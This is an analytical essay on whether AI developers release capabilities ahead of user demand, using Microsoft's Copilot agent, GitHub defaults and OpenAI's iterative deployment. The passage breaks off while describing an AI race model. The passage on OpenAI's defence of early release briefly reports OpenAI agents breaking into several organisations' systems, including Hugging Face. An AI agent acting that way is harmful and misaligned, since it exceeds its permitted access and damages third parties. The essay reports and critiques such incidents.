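# When developers push AI capabilities ahead of user demand: effects on testing, consent, feedback and regulation

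## What it means to build ahead of demand

Technology push is innovation that starts from what a supplier can build, while demand pull starts from an existing need or market. Economists have argued since the 1960s over which drives technical change, using examples such as missiles, chemicals and wind turbines. AI companies often practice technology push by adding new capabilities to products before many users have asked for them, which may affect how safe the products are.

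On 22 April 2026, Microsoft changed what Copilot, its AI assistant, does inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Early versions could answer questions about a document but did badly when asked to change it. The new version makes multi-step edits in the file itself, such as restructuring a report or building the formulas and charts in a workbook. According to Microsoft's *Copilot’s agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026), this is now the "default experience" for subscribers to Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Premium, and is also available on the Personal and Family plans. TechSpot, in *Microsoft rolls out Copilot "vibe working" mode for Word, Excel, and PowerPoint*, dates the agent mode to 2025, so the April release mainly changed who got the feature and how.

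Microsoft explains the timing by capability rather than demand, saying that the underlying AI models were not powerful enough to operate the applications when Copilot first shipped, and now they are. But the company also reports that it built the feature with customers, who got the most value when Copilot did the work rather than only suggesting steps. People have long wanted help with spreadsheets, but it is harder to say whether they wanted a program that edits the workbook for them, and until recently few of them had any way to find out.

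### The argument over push and pull

Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, gave the classic statement of the push view in 1945. He described a progression from basic science to applied research, then to product development and finally to commercial products. Critics later named this the "linear model". *Policy and Innovation in Low-Carbon Energy Technologies* (Nemet, 2007), a doctoral thesis that reviews the debate, records two main complaints, that the model ignores prices and everything else that makes an invention profitable, and that it runs in only one direction, with no way for experience in the market to prompt further research.

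In the 1960s, the economist Jacob Schmookler made the best-known case that demand drives invention. He studied more than a hundred years of patent records from several sectors and found that patenting rose and fell with an industry's output, but with a lag. If inventions created markets, one would expect the patents to come first, so Schmookler concluded that demand drove invention and even denied that technical progress had an independent role.

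Nemet compares case histories from two US government agencies that disagreed about whether innovation starts with demand or with research. The Department of Defense's Project HINDSIGHT examined 710 key events in the development of weapons and satellites, and attributed nearly 95 percent of them to a recognised defence need and 0.3 percent to undirected science. The National Science Foundation replied with TRACES, which followed 341 research events behind five technologies, including the video tape recorder and oral contraceptives, and concluded that basic research dominates when the history goes back about thirty years. Both agencies had budgets to defend, but they disagreed partly because they looked back over different periods. Tracing almost any product's history further back shifts its starting point from someone's need to laboratory research.

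In 1979 David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg reviewed the empirical studies arguing that demand drives innovation and found that they used different definitions of "demand". Some definitions were so broad that no evidence could count against the theory. If demand means any human need, the theory can explain every product that sells after the fact. The same criticism applies to AI, because people's desire to save time would justify releasing nearly any software. Mowery and Rosenberg also argued that demand explains small improvements much better than breakthroughs, and that innovation needs a technical opportunity and a market at the same time.

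Most scholars concluded that innovation depends on both technical opportunity and market demand. Christopher Freeman surveyed 40 innovations and found that the successful ones combined the two. Vivien Walsh, studying the chemical industry, found that scientific breakthroughs mattered more early in a technology's life and demand mattered more once it had matured. As Godin and Lane recount in *Pushes and Pulls* (2013), the demand-pull idea appeared in the 1960s, was developed into formal models in the 1970s and 1980s, and was then absorbed into models with many causes. *Technology push and demand pull perspectives in innovation studies* (Di Stefano, Gambardella and Verona, 2012) maps the most influential articles by which ones later authors cite together. It gives demand a more precise role as a source of innovation and adds the firm itself, whose competences determine whether it can match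 what is technically possible to what people will buy.

### Two studies, and what they leave out

Nemet (2009), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, tested the hypothesis that demand drives invention in a favorable case, wind power. Government policy had created a multi-billion-dollar market, so inventors had good reason to expect a profit. Nemet compared the market's growth with filings of patents that many later patents cite, a common proxy for important inventions. These filings fell steeply just as the market began to grow rapidly.

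He offers several explanations. The industry converged quickly on one dominant turbine design, which left little room for a radically different machine. Inventors doubted that the policies would last, and an invention that takes years to pay off is risky if it depends on a subsidy that may end. Public research funding and presidential interest in energy were also falling. The result therefore shows only that a large market, created by policies that inventors did not trust to last, failed to prompt major inventions in one technology.

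Hötte (2023), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, used a much wider net: 307 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012. Hötte connected them in two networks, one showing which industries buy goods from which, the other showing whose patents cite whose. An industry can then feel a push in two ways. Its own patenting may precede growth in its sales, or growth and invention among its suppliers may spread to it. Pull is the mirror image, with sales growth preceding patents, or customers' growth spreading back to their suppliers. For the spread between industries Hötte computes

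$$\text{Spill}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} l_{ij} A_j$$

where $A_j$ is the size of industry $j$, in goods produced or in patents. On the supply side $l_{ij}$ equals one if industry $j$ provides at least five percent of industry $i$'s inputs, and zero otherwise. On the demand side the same sum runs over customers that account for at least five percent of industry $i$'s revenue or patent citations.

The evidence supported push. Industries whose suppliers were inventing more went on to sell more and invent more themselves, and the pattern was much stronger after 2000. The evidence did not support pull as a driver of growth or innovation, and heavier use of an industry's inventions by its customers even had a weak negative association with further invention. Not all earlier work agrees. Hötte cites one study of business cycles in which output drove innovation and not the reverse, and another in which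 the two forces were impossible to tell apart.

Both designs may also favour technology push. Hötte warns that patents indicate radical innovation but are a poor guide to how technology spreads and is used. Nemet looked only at the most important patents. If Mowery and Rosenberg were right that demand mostly produces small improvements, then both studies measured the kind of innovation that demand influences least.

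Neither study measured safety. A highly cited patent may describe a better brake or just a longer blade. Convergence on one turbine design might make the technology safer, because every operator meets the same faults, or more fragile, because every machine has them, and a count of patents can't show which. Hötte's output figures count a dangerous product the same as a safe one of equal value. The studies do suggest that building before buyers ask is a normal way for industries to grow, so the mere fact that an AI company has done it is evidence of neither recklessness nor care.

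Both studies also concern invention and growth, and barely cover how a product reaches the people who end up with it. A supplier in Hötte's data may have invented something nobody requested, but its customers could still choose whether to buy it.

### Learning what one wants by using it

Demand articulation is innovation scholars' term for how people work out what they want from a new technology. In an established market, buyers can say exactly what they want and compare prices. With something new, the producer has little more than a blueprint to show, and the buyer may never have thought of that kind of solution. Before mobile phones existed, people wanted to talk over long distances, but nobody could have told a manufacturer that they wanted text messages.

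Morris Teubal, an economist who studied the problem in the 1970s, ranked market signals by how specific they are. The vaguest is a need, followed by a class of product, the product's basic functions, and its specifications. An office worker might express a need by complaining that the monthly report takes two days. Asking for an AI assistant takes more knowledge, and asking for one that can edit the workbook takes more still. The worker would need a good deal of experience, possibly some of it bad, to insist that the assistant ask before deleting a column.

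Being "ahead of demand" is a matter of degree. Users already needed to produce documents faster before the Copilot release, but most had probably not yet worked out what an agent in Excel should and should not do.

Microsoft published figures that fit the idea that people come to want a feature after using it. Over the month before the announcement, attempts per user per week rose by 52 percent in Word, 67 percent in Excel and 11 percent in PowerPoint. Retention of new users rose by 11, 50 and 36 percent respectively, and the rate of thumbs-up ratings by 21, 65 and 25 percent. The rise in attempts is the weakest evidence of demand, since people try what the software puts in front of them. Retention and ratings are better evidence because they depend on what happened after the first try. But Microsoft gives no starting levels or numbers of users, and people who press a thumbs-up button are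 not a random sample.

Suppliers can also learn what users need before a product is in use. Project SAPPHO, a British study from the 1970s, compared successful innovations with similar ones that failed and found that the factor that best separated them was how well the innovator understood users' needs. Demand articulation can also become an excuse, because a supplier can defend any unwanted feature as one that people have not yet learned to want. That claim is meaningful only if the supplier can name a result that would refute it, such as most people trying the feature once and never returning.

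### Four signs of supplier-driven deployment

In supplier-driven deployment, the supplier puts a capability into people's hands on its own initiative, through defaults, bundling, forced updates or heavy promotion. The term describes how a product reaches people, whereas technology push describes where it came from. Outsiders cannot read a company's motives, but they can check for four signs.

Default activation is the easiest to check. A feature is either on until the user turns it off (opt-out) or off until the user turns it on (opt-in). In August 2026 GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, announced that it would merge its Copilot chat and coding agent under one policy, "enabled by default after launch", no earlier than 28 September (GitHub, 2026). Before the merger, a team could keep the chat and decline the agent. After it, customers who opted out would lose Copilot on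 both the website and the mobile app. Suppliers choose these defaults and can set them differently for each feature. In November GitHub added a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, to Copilot but left it off for business customers until an administrator switched it on, according to its weekly release notes (GitHub, 2026).

Users have noticed that AI features are arriving before they ask for them. EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from an American digital rights group, begins with the impression that every update adds AI features, which some people like and others find a hindrance. *Microsoft makes major Teams AI U-turn following user revolt* (Moore, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after complaints, Microsoft agreed to let users of its meeting software Teams turn off Copilot and two related tools. The same month, Meta's image generator for Instagram, by then paused, set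 off a wider argument over whether such features should require users to opt in. Iowa Public Radio's *Opt in or opt out?* (2026) covered that argument.

Bundling means selling or installing a new product as part of one the customer already has. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* describes a case that Australia's consumer regulator filed in October 2025, after Microsoft added Copilot to its home plans and raised the yearly price of the Personal plan from $109 to $159 and of the Family plan from $139 to $179. The regulator alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept the change or cancel, although a "Classic" plan without Copilot was still available at the old price. Subscribers saw that plan only after they had begun to cancel. iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reports that Microsoft later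 offered customers a switch to the Classic plan and a refund. Britain's competition regulator was investigating similar conduct in July 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*.

Whatever the courts decide, the case shows why bundling makes demand harder to measure. A subscriber who renews to keep Word also counts as a paying Copilot customer. The ACCC believes many subscribers would have picked the Classic plan if they had known about it. That is plausible, but it won't have been tested until subscribers choose between the two plans with both clearly shown.

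The next sign is low voluntary uptake, or an unwillingness to pay, when people have a real alternative. It is the most informative of the four signs and the hardest to observe, as Mozilla found with its Firefox browser. After Mozilla's chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, talked about bringing AI into it, users objected loudly, and the company hurried out a switch that turns the AI features off. Enzor-DeMeo (2026) writes in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that in the following months, about 1 percent of users turned off all the AI features and 3 percent turned off particular ones, more often generative features than tools such as translation. These figures could mean that the protesters were few, or that most people never open the settings, in which case a 1 percent opt-out rate would be compatible with very little demand.

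Payment is a clearer sign of demand, but an imperfect one. Google's "auto browse", an agent that carries out tasks in Chrome, is built into a browser that people already have, but at first only subscribers to the company's most expensive AI plans could use it. *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Google extended it to a cheaper plan in the United States and India in December 2026. Those users have paid for AI, but they may have paid for some other part of the plan.

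Finally, developers may promote a capability before anyone has stated a use for it. The sign is a campaign that describes what a system can do and leaves customers to find a reason to use it. This is easy to confuse with promoting a feature before it is available, which a company may do even when customers have asked for the feature. Microsoft promoted features ahead of availability at its Ignite conference in November 2026, where it made 59 announcements. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 separate features in them, only 76 of which were generally available that day.

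The April Copilot release clearly shows the first two signs, because it was on by default for some subscribers and came inside products they already had. The evidence for the other two is mixed, since Microsoft named the tasks it had in mind and reported rising use. None of the signs proves harm, as spell-checkers are also on by default.

### Building, releasing and getting people to use

Arguments about AI often treat building, releasing and using a capability as a single event. A company builds a capability when it gets a system to do something new, and releases it when people outside the company can obtain it. People may or may not then use it in their ordinary work. Many of the features at Ignite existed in some form but had not reached general release. Auto browse has been released, but only to paying users. Copilot's agent has been released and is on by default for some subscribers,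 but that does not establish how many of them let it work on important documents.

The distinction between building, releasing and using a capability matters because different people control each step and each carries different risks. Research teams and their budgets determine what a company builds. Release is a product decision that gives everyone access, including the few who mean harm. Use depends on habits, employers and default settings, and wider use leads to more ordinary mistakes. Suppose an agent damages a file once in every 10,000 tasks. If 100 people each give it ten tasks a week, it will damage about one file every ten weeks. If ten million people do the same, it will damage about 10,000 files a week.

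### Agents, and four questions to ask

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools, such as sending messages, buying things or editing files, with limited supervision. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until somebody follows it, but an agent may have already put its mistake in the user's spreadsheet. For this reason, Microsoft calls user control "non-negotiable" and says people must be able to review changes and keep what they want. The agent was already the default when Microsoft said this in an announcement, and the improvements it planned next included easier previews of changes and more reliable editing of complex work such as finance spreadsheets and legal documents.

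Releasing a product ahead of demand raises the question of whether its developer has tested it well. Carmakers have faced this question with driver assistance systems, which steer, brake or accelerate while a human driver remains responsible. Their engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the stated conditions in which the maker intends a system to work and has tested it, such as a motorway in dry weather. An agent in Word has no such obvious limits. Its user may give it a school newsletter or a contract, and if buyers have never said what they want it for, the developer has to guess what to test. However, a developer who is not filling an order has no customer's deadline to meet, which may leave more time for testing.

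Building ahead of demand also raises a problem of consent. Someone who buys a product for one purpose may later find that it does another, because the maker has changed its software remotely through an over-the-air update. An owner who says nothing after such an update may agree with the change, not care about it, or not know about it.

AI developers often defend early release as iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems to the public to learn from use and give society time to adapt. This defence depends on whether developers get feedback they can learn from, a question that wind turbine makers in Denmark and the United States faced decades earlier. People who sought out a tool will report different problems from people who found it already switched on, and some of the second group will stop using it without reporting anything.

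The last question is whether regulators can still act. Type approval requires an authority to approve a product's design before anyone may sell it. Under self-certification, the maker declares that the product meets the rules, and the regulator checks afterwards. Checking afterwards takes time, even when the dispute is only about prices and plans. Microsoft added Copilot to Australian home subscriptions on 31 October 2024, and the ACCC went to court on 27 October 2025.

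## The case for releasing capabilities before users ask for them

OpenAI defends early release, which it calls iterative deployment. Its 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI planned to release a series of increasingly powerful systems on the way to AGI and learn from running each one, because it wanted to avoid having only "one shot to get it right" with a system whose mistakes could be catastrophic.

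### OpenAI's reasons

One reason to release capabilities early is that developers cannot foresee everything people will do with a system. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and OpenAI (2024) repeated the line when advising the US government on whether developers should publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Its experience with GPT-3 supports this. About two years after opening that language model to outside developers in June 2020, OpenAI reported that misuse had often taken different forms from the ones it had feared most. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited use by OpenAI's own staff exposed failures its tests had missed. The company paused access and rebuilt the safeguards before restoring access for some of them.

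OpenAI also argues that society adapts better to small steps. People can try a system, find out what it does badly, and change their laws and working habits before a stronger one arrives. OpenAI says they can also work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". If people work out what they want from agents by using them, a developer who waits for users to ask may wait a long time, and neither users nor regulators will get any practice with a weak agent before they meet a strong one.

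By 2025, OpenAI had tied its case for early release to a view of how AI progresses. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. On that view, today's systems reveal little about AGI, so developers can only rehearse for it by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, in which experience with each one helps make the next one safe, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This argument depends largely on how well lessons from one system apply to the next, and the same document acknowledges that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

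In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, added a political reason. He argues in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that a handful of companies could control superintelligence, and that it would be much better to spread the power by giving capable AI to as many people as possible. He also writes that society needs time to contend with each new level of capability, and that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. In an interview reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said that AI's benefits justify some hacks, scams and misuse, but not the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control.

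OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of several organisations, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which gave critics an example of such harm. Altman answered on 18 November 2026 that the incidents were part of learning. He said the only way OpenAI knows to make the technology safe is to confront reality, according to *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

### How many trials it takes

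Statistics gives another reason to doubt that a developer can establish safety before release. Suppose an agent completes $n$ test tasks without a failure. If it fails with probability $p$ on each task, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95 percent standard, is the one at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

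By the statistical rule of three, a developer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that an agent fails on fewer than one task in 10,000.

To have a good chance of passing, the agent has to fail much less often than once in 10,000 tasks. An agent with exactly that failure rate would get through 30,000 tasks without a failure only one time in twenty. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 134,000. If the developer allows one failure during the test, the number of runs needed rises from 30,000 to about 47,000.

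*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to be driven to demonstrate their safety. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015.

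*With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), published by the American research institute RAND, suggests that it may be impossible for anyone, including regulators, to gauge the cars' safety accurately until very many of them are on the road. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, modelled the trade-off between small short-term risks and larger later gains. If self-driving cars already crash less than people do, and improve faster the more they drive, then waiting until they are nearly perfect leads to more deaths. This conclusion depends on both conditions, and establishing the first requires some evidence of safety before release.

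The rule of three assumes independent trials, unchanged software and tests that resemble real use. None of these holds well for an AI agent:

- **Independent trials.** Running an agent 30,000 times on variations of the same 300 spreadsheets may reveal little more than running it 300 times, because one flaw will show up in all the similar files or in none.
- **Unchanged software.** After an update, the earlier runs describe a different product, so strictly the count starts again.
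- **Realistic tests.** Engineers who test a product that nobody has asked for have to invent the tasks, and users will bring others.

For these reasons, a clean laboratory record is weaker evidence than the formula implies, which strengthens the case for release. But the first two problems also affect evidence from real use, especially if the developer changes the product every few weeks.

The calculation is also a poor argument for releasing an agent to everyone at once. A car has to cover its miles in real time, but a developer can run thousands of agent tasks in parallel. When a test needs real users, a few thousand are often enough. If 3,000 people each give an agent ten tasks a week, they produce 30,000 trials in the first week, and an agent that damages a file once in 10,000 tasks will damage about three. Releasing it to ten million users instead would cause more than 3,000 times as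 much damage, and the developer would learn of the flaw hardly any sooner.

Very wide release helps reveal very rare failures. Ruling out a failure that occurs once per 100 million tasks takes about 300 million tasks without that failure, which ten million users would complete in three weeks. Whether this justifies release depends on how bad the failure could be. Kalra and Paddock called for new ways of demonstrating that self-driving cars are safe, and for regulations designed to change with the technology. They did not recommend selling the cars to find out how safe they were.

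### Safety features that few buyers wanted

Carmakers and governments have pushed several safety features that buyers showed little interest in but that later saved many lives. In 1956 Ford made a deep-dish steering wheel and stronger door latches standard, sold seat belts and a padded dashboard as extras, and advertised the package heavily. The most often repeated figure is that 2 percent of buyers ordered the belts, though some histories put the share several times higher. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and car executives long cited the episode as proof that safety does not sell.

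The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that seat belts saved about 330,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than all other vehicle safety technologies combined. There is no good estimate for Ford's package alone. Ford was right about the value of seat belts, but it achieved little by offering them for sale. Most of those lives were saved after governments had required carmakers to fit belts and people to wear them.

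Airbags sold even worse at first. General Motors offered them on some of its larger cars from 1974 to 1976 and sold only about 10,000. After that, the pressure to adopt them came mostly from the government, which made them compulsory in new American cars in the late 1990s after long resistance from carmakers. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017. It also attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008, many of them children, to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Experience on the road led carmakers to fit less forceful airbags in the late 1990s, and these deaths became much rarer.

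Mercedes-Benz and its supplier Bosch introduced electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, in 1995. Two years later, Mercedes made it standard on its small A-Class after one of the cars rolled over in a Swedish magazine's swerve test. Buyers still knew so little about it in 2007 that the European Commission and road safety groups started a publicity campaign to explain it. That year the US regulator, NHTSA, required it on all new light vehicles by the 2012 model year. About 29 percent of 2006 models already had it. NHTSA estimates that it saved nearly 2,000 lives in the United States in 2015.

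These cases show that low demand for a feature is poor evidence that it has little value. A driver who has never had a serious skid cannot easily judge the value of a system that prevents skids, and someone who has never used an agent is in a similar position. But people remember these features because they worked, and a fair test would also count the features that carmakers pushed and later dropped. The successful features were also meant to reduce known dangers, and engineers could use crash tests or track tests to measure whether they did. An agent that rewrites a report may be useful, but it introduces a new risk.

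Stability control was also easier to evaluate because it reached some car models before others, so researchers could compare the crash records of models with and without it before the government required it on every car. A supplier that switches on a feature for all its customers on the same day gives up that comparison.

### When it is safe to learn from use

Releasing a product to find its faults makes sense when the harms are small, visible and reversible, and when the developer will act on them. OpenAI has accepted part of this. In 2023 it wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. In 2025 it added that it might confine a risky model to trusted users or release only tools the model had helped develop.

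The harms are no longer reliably small. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra. If those safeguards fail, the victims may include people who have never used an OpenAI product, so the argument that people should learn "while the stakes are relatively low" applies less well to Astra than to GPT-3.

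Whether harm is visible depends on what companies record and publish. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, could compare the two only because Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Other companies report their crashes, as the law requires, but not their miles, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate. A wrong formula in a workbook is harder to notice than a crash. It may go unnoticed for months, and the workbook's owner may never trace it to the agent.

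On reversibility, OpenAI has a good argument for releasing its main models to outside developers through an API, a connection that lets other software use a model while it stays on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI explained that it can restrict this access if a harmful use appears. For example, with Microsoft's help, it disrupted state-backed hackers who were abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the hackers had held copies of the weights, OpenAI could not have cut them off. Withdrawing a model only prevents further harm, though, and does not recall an email that an agent has sent or restore a file that nobody backed up.

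Developers have some reason to act on what they learn. RAND warned in 2016 that if a self-driving car that was not quite ready crashed, public anger could stop the whole industry. OpenAI is also sometimes willing to hold back. AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company halted the rollout of a more advanced model over safety concerns. It introduced Dots, which are always-on agents, the next day. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while insisting that developers continue to build smarter AI. OpenAI still largely decides for itself what evidence is enough to make it stop.

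### GPT-2 and gradual release

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in stages. In February 2019 the company published a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion, partly because it feared people would use it to write phishing emails. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

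The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller models, but it could not stop other groups from building the technology. After six months, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although none had publicly released a full-size model. When OpenAI published the full model, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

In 2025 OpenAI presented the GPT-2 release as an example of the "outsized caution" that followed from its old belief in a sudden jump to AGI. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, who had helped plan the release, objected that it was itself iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He wrote that none of this had depended on expecting AGI to arrive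 suddenly.

OpenAI's other statements support Brundage. The company told the US government in 2024 that it had staged the release to see each version's effects, and that the lack of significant misuse gave it the confidence to publish the full model. Altman calls the original worry "misplaced" in retrospect, but also says it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. OpenAI learned that the danger was small by staging the release, so the good result does not show that the precaution was a mistake.

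Brundage was more worried about what the revised history would justify. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that required people who raise concerns to have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without it the company would "just keep shipping". Iterative deployment is supposed to produce evidence about danger, but if a developer won't slow down until it has that evidence, the evidence has to come from harm to the public.

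The dispute depends on the difference between two practices that are both called iterative deployment. In a gradual release, the developer starts with a weaker version or a small group of users and studies the results before going further. In an early release, the developer gives the product to everyone sooner and studies the results afterwards. OpenAI's reasons mostly support gradual release. For example, the company found the failures in its long-running model while only some of its own staff had access.

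Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems may differ greatly from their predecessors. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, warned that gradual rollouts can still expose the public to harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them.

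Microsoft's Copilot agent falls between the two practices. The company had months of experience with the agent before making it the default for some subscribers, but its published figures do not include how often the agent damaged a document or what error rate would have delayed the wider release.

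## The case that supplier-led release weakens safety checks

Critics of supplier-led release argue that buyers help keep products safe, but only when they know what they are buying and why. Suppose a hospital orders a new payroll system. Its managers write down what the system must do, including how it should treat night shifts. Before paying, they run it alongside the old system for a month, compare the payslips, and can refuse delivery if the figures disagree. If errors appear later, the payroll staff can name the requirement the supplier missed, and if thousands of nurses go unpaid, their union will take the matter to politicians.

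The hospital has provided five checks that work even when the supplier is careless: a specification, a test on delivery, the power to refuse, informed complaints and political pressure.

### How the checks can disappear

When a supplier adds an agent to software that people already use, no buyer has written a specification for it. The supplier's own description is then the only standard. If the supplier promises help with editing, that does not establish whether the agent may delete a column that looks redundant, so a user who loses the column cannot show that the product failed to do what it should.

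Over-the-air updates make it harder for customers to test software before they use it. A customer who tested a product in March may have different software in April, and people often first try a new feature on a real task with real files. Large organisations can try an update on a few machines first, but households and small firms rarely do. Suppliers can choose to let customers test first, as GitHub did for business customers with Claude Fable 5.2.

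Bundles such as GitHub's merged chat and agent, or Microsoft's Copilot plans in Australia, make it harder to refuse a product because customers who decline it also lose something else. The supplier therefore keeps revenue from people who would have refused the agent alone. This weakens a check on safety, since losing that revenue would give the supplier a reason to fix the product.

Complaints also become less useful for finding faults. A payroll clerk knows what a correct payslip looks like, but someone who never asked for an agent may not know that it changed a file, or whether the change was a fault. Microsoft added an off switch for Copilot in Teams in response to complaints, but engineers learn little about how a feature fails from hearing that people do not want it.

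Political pressure builds most easily when many people can see the same loss and its cause. In the Australian case, a price rise appeared on every subscriber's bill. An agent's mistakes may waste an hour of each of a million users' time or leave them with a wrong figure, and few will know that others were affected.

If buyers check less, safety depends more on the supplier's own testing, and so on whether the supplier can afford to take its time.

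### Spending that needs users

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, attributes much of the rush to release AI to money. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that putting AI into everything gives companies power that goes far beyond their wealth. Its chapter *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (AI Now Institute, 2025) describes firms spending billions on an unproven technology with little market demand and "throwing product use cases at the wall to see what sticks". Kate Brennan of the institute says the companies' capital spending leads them to promote AI everywhere, whether or not customers want it.

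Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are on course to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, reports Bloomberg's count of future commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Alphabet's commitments exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times their level a year before, and some of the leases run for 30 years. The companies count these commitments differently, and not all of the money is for data centres.

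Anthropic's commitments are large even compared with these. Its amended stock market filing of 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, which would reduce the company's margins.

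A company pays for a leased data centre whether or not anyone uses it. Once it has signed the lease, serving an extra user costs relatively little and may bring in revenue, so a company with idle capacity has a reason to find users quickly. Turning a feature on by default attracts users faster than leaving people to look for it, and each extra month of testing delays any income from them.

This explains why a company would push people to use AI, but it does not show that any company therefore cut its testing. AI Now's claim about weak demand is also dated. Chittum (2026) found both strong demand for AI and enormous spending in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. A company whose data centres are full has less reason to press unwanted features on people, and some companies may have signed leases because customers were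 already waiting. But strong demand for AI in general does not show that people wanted a particular agent in their word processor.

### Who hands over control

For *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues, all from Hugging Face, collected descriptions of agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They then worked out how more autonomy would affect values such as accuracy, privacy and safety.

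They distinguish five levels. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the levels above, the model selects between paths in the program, then selects tools and how to use them, and then controls which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level it writes and runs new code. The authors conclude that the more control a user cedes, the greater the risk to people:

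- Errors build on one another, because a wrong choice of tool early on affects every later step.
- An agent with access to calendars, contacts and messages can expose more if something goes wrong, and an attacker who hijacks it can reach all the systems connected to it.
- Developers of agents at the first four levels control what code the agent can use, so they can block some kinds of breach in advance. They lose much of that protection when the agent writes its own code.

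The authors therefore oppose building fully autonomous agents and prefer systems that leave people some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by comparing different warning systems.

When suppliers drive deployment, users don't always choose to give up control. Someone who installs an agent has decided to do so, but an update can give the AI more autonomy without any such decision from the user. Copilot's April release did this to some subscribers. Those who had learned how far to trust its answers knew much less about how far to trust its edits.

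Mitchell and colleagues reason from examples rather than accident counts, so their work cannot show how much risk each level of autonomy adds. They also accept that more autonomy can make an agent more helpful. Their argument supports limits on autonomy more directly than limits on early release, because an agent would have the same powers if users had asked for it.

### A race between two teams

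Competition may push developers to release sooner than they otherwise would. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

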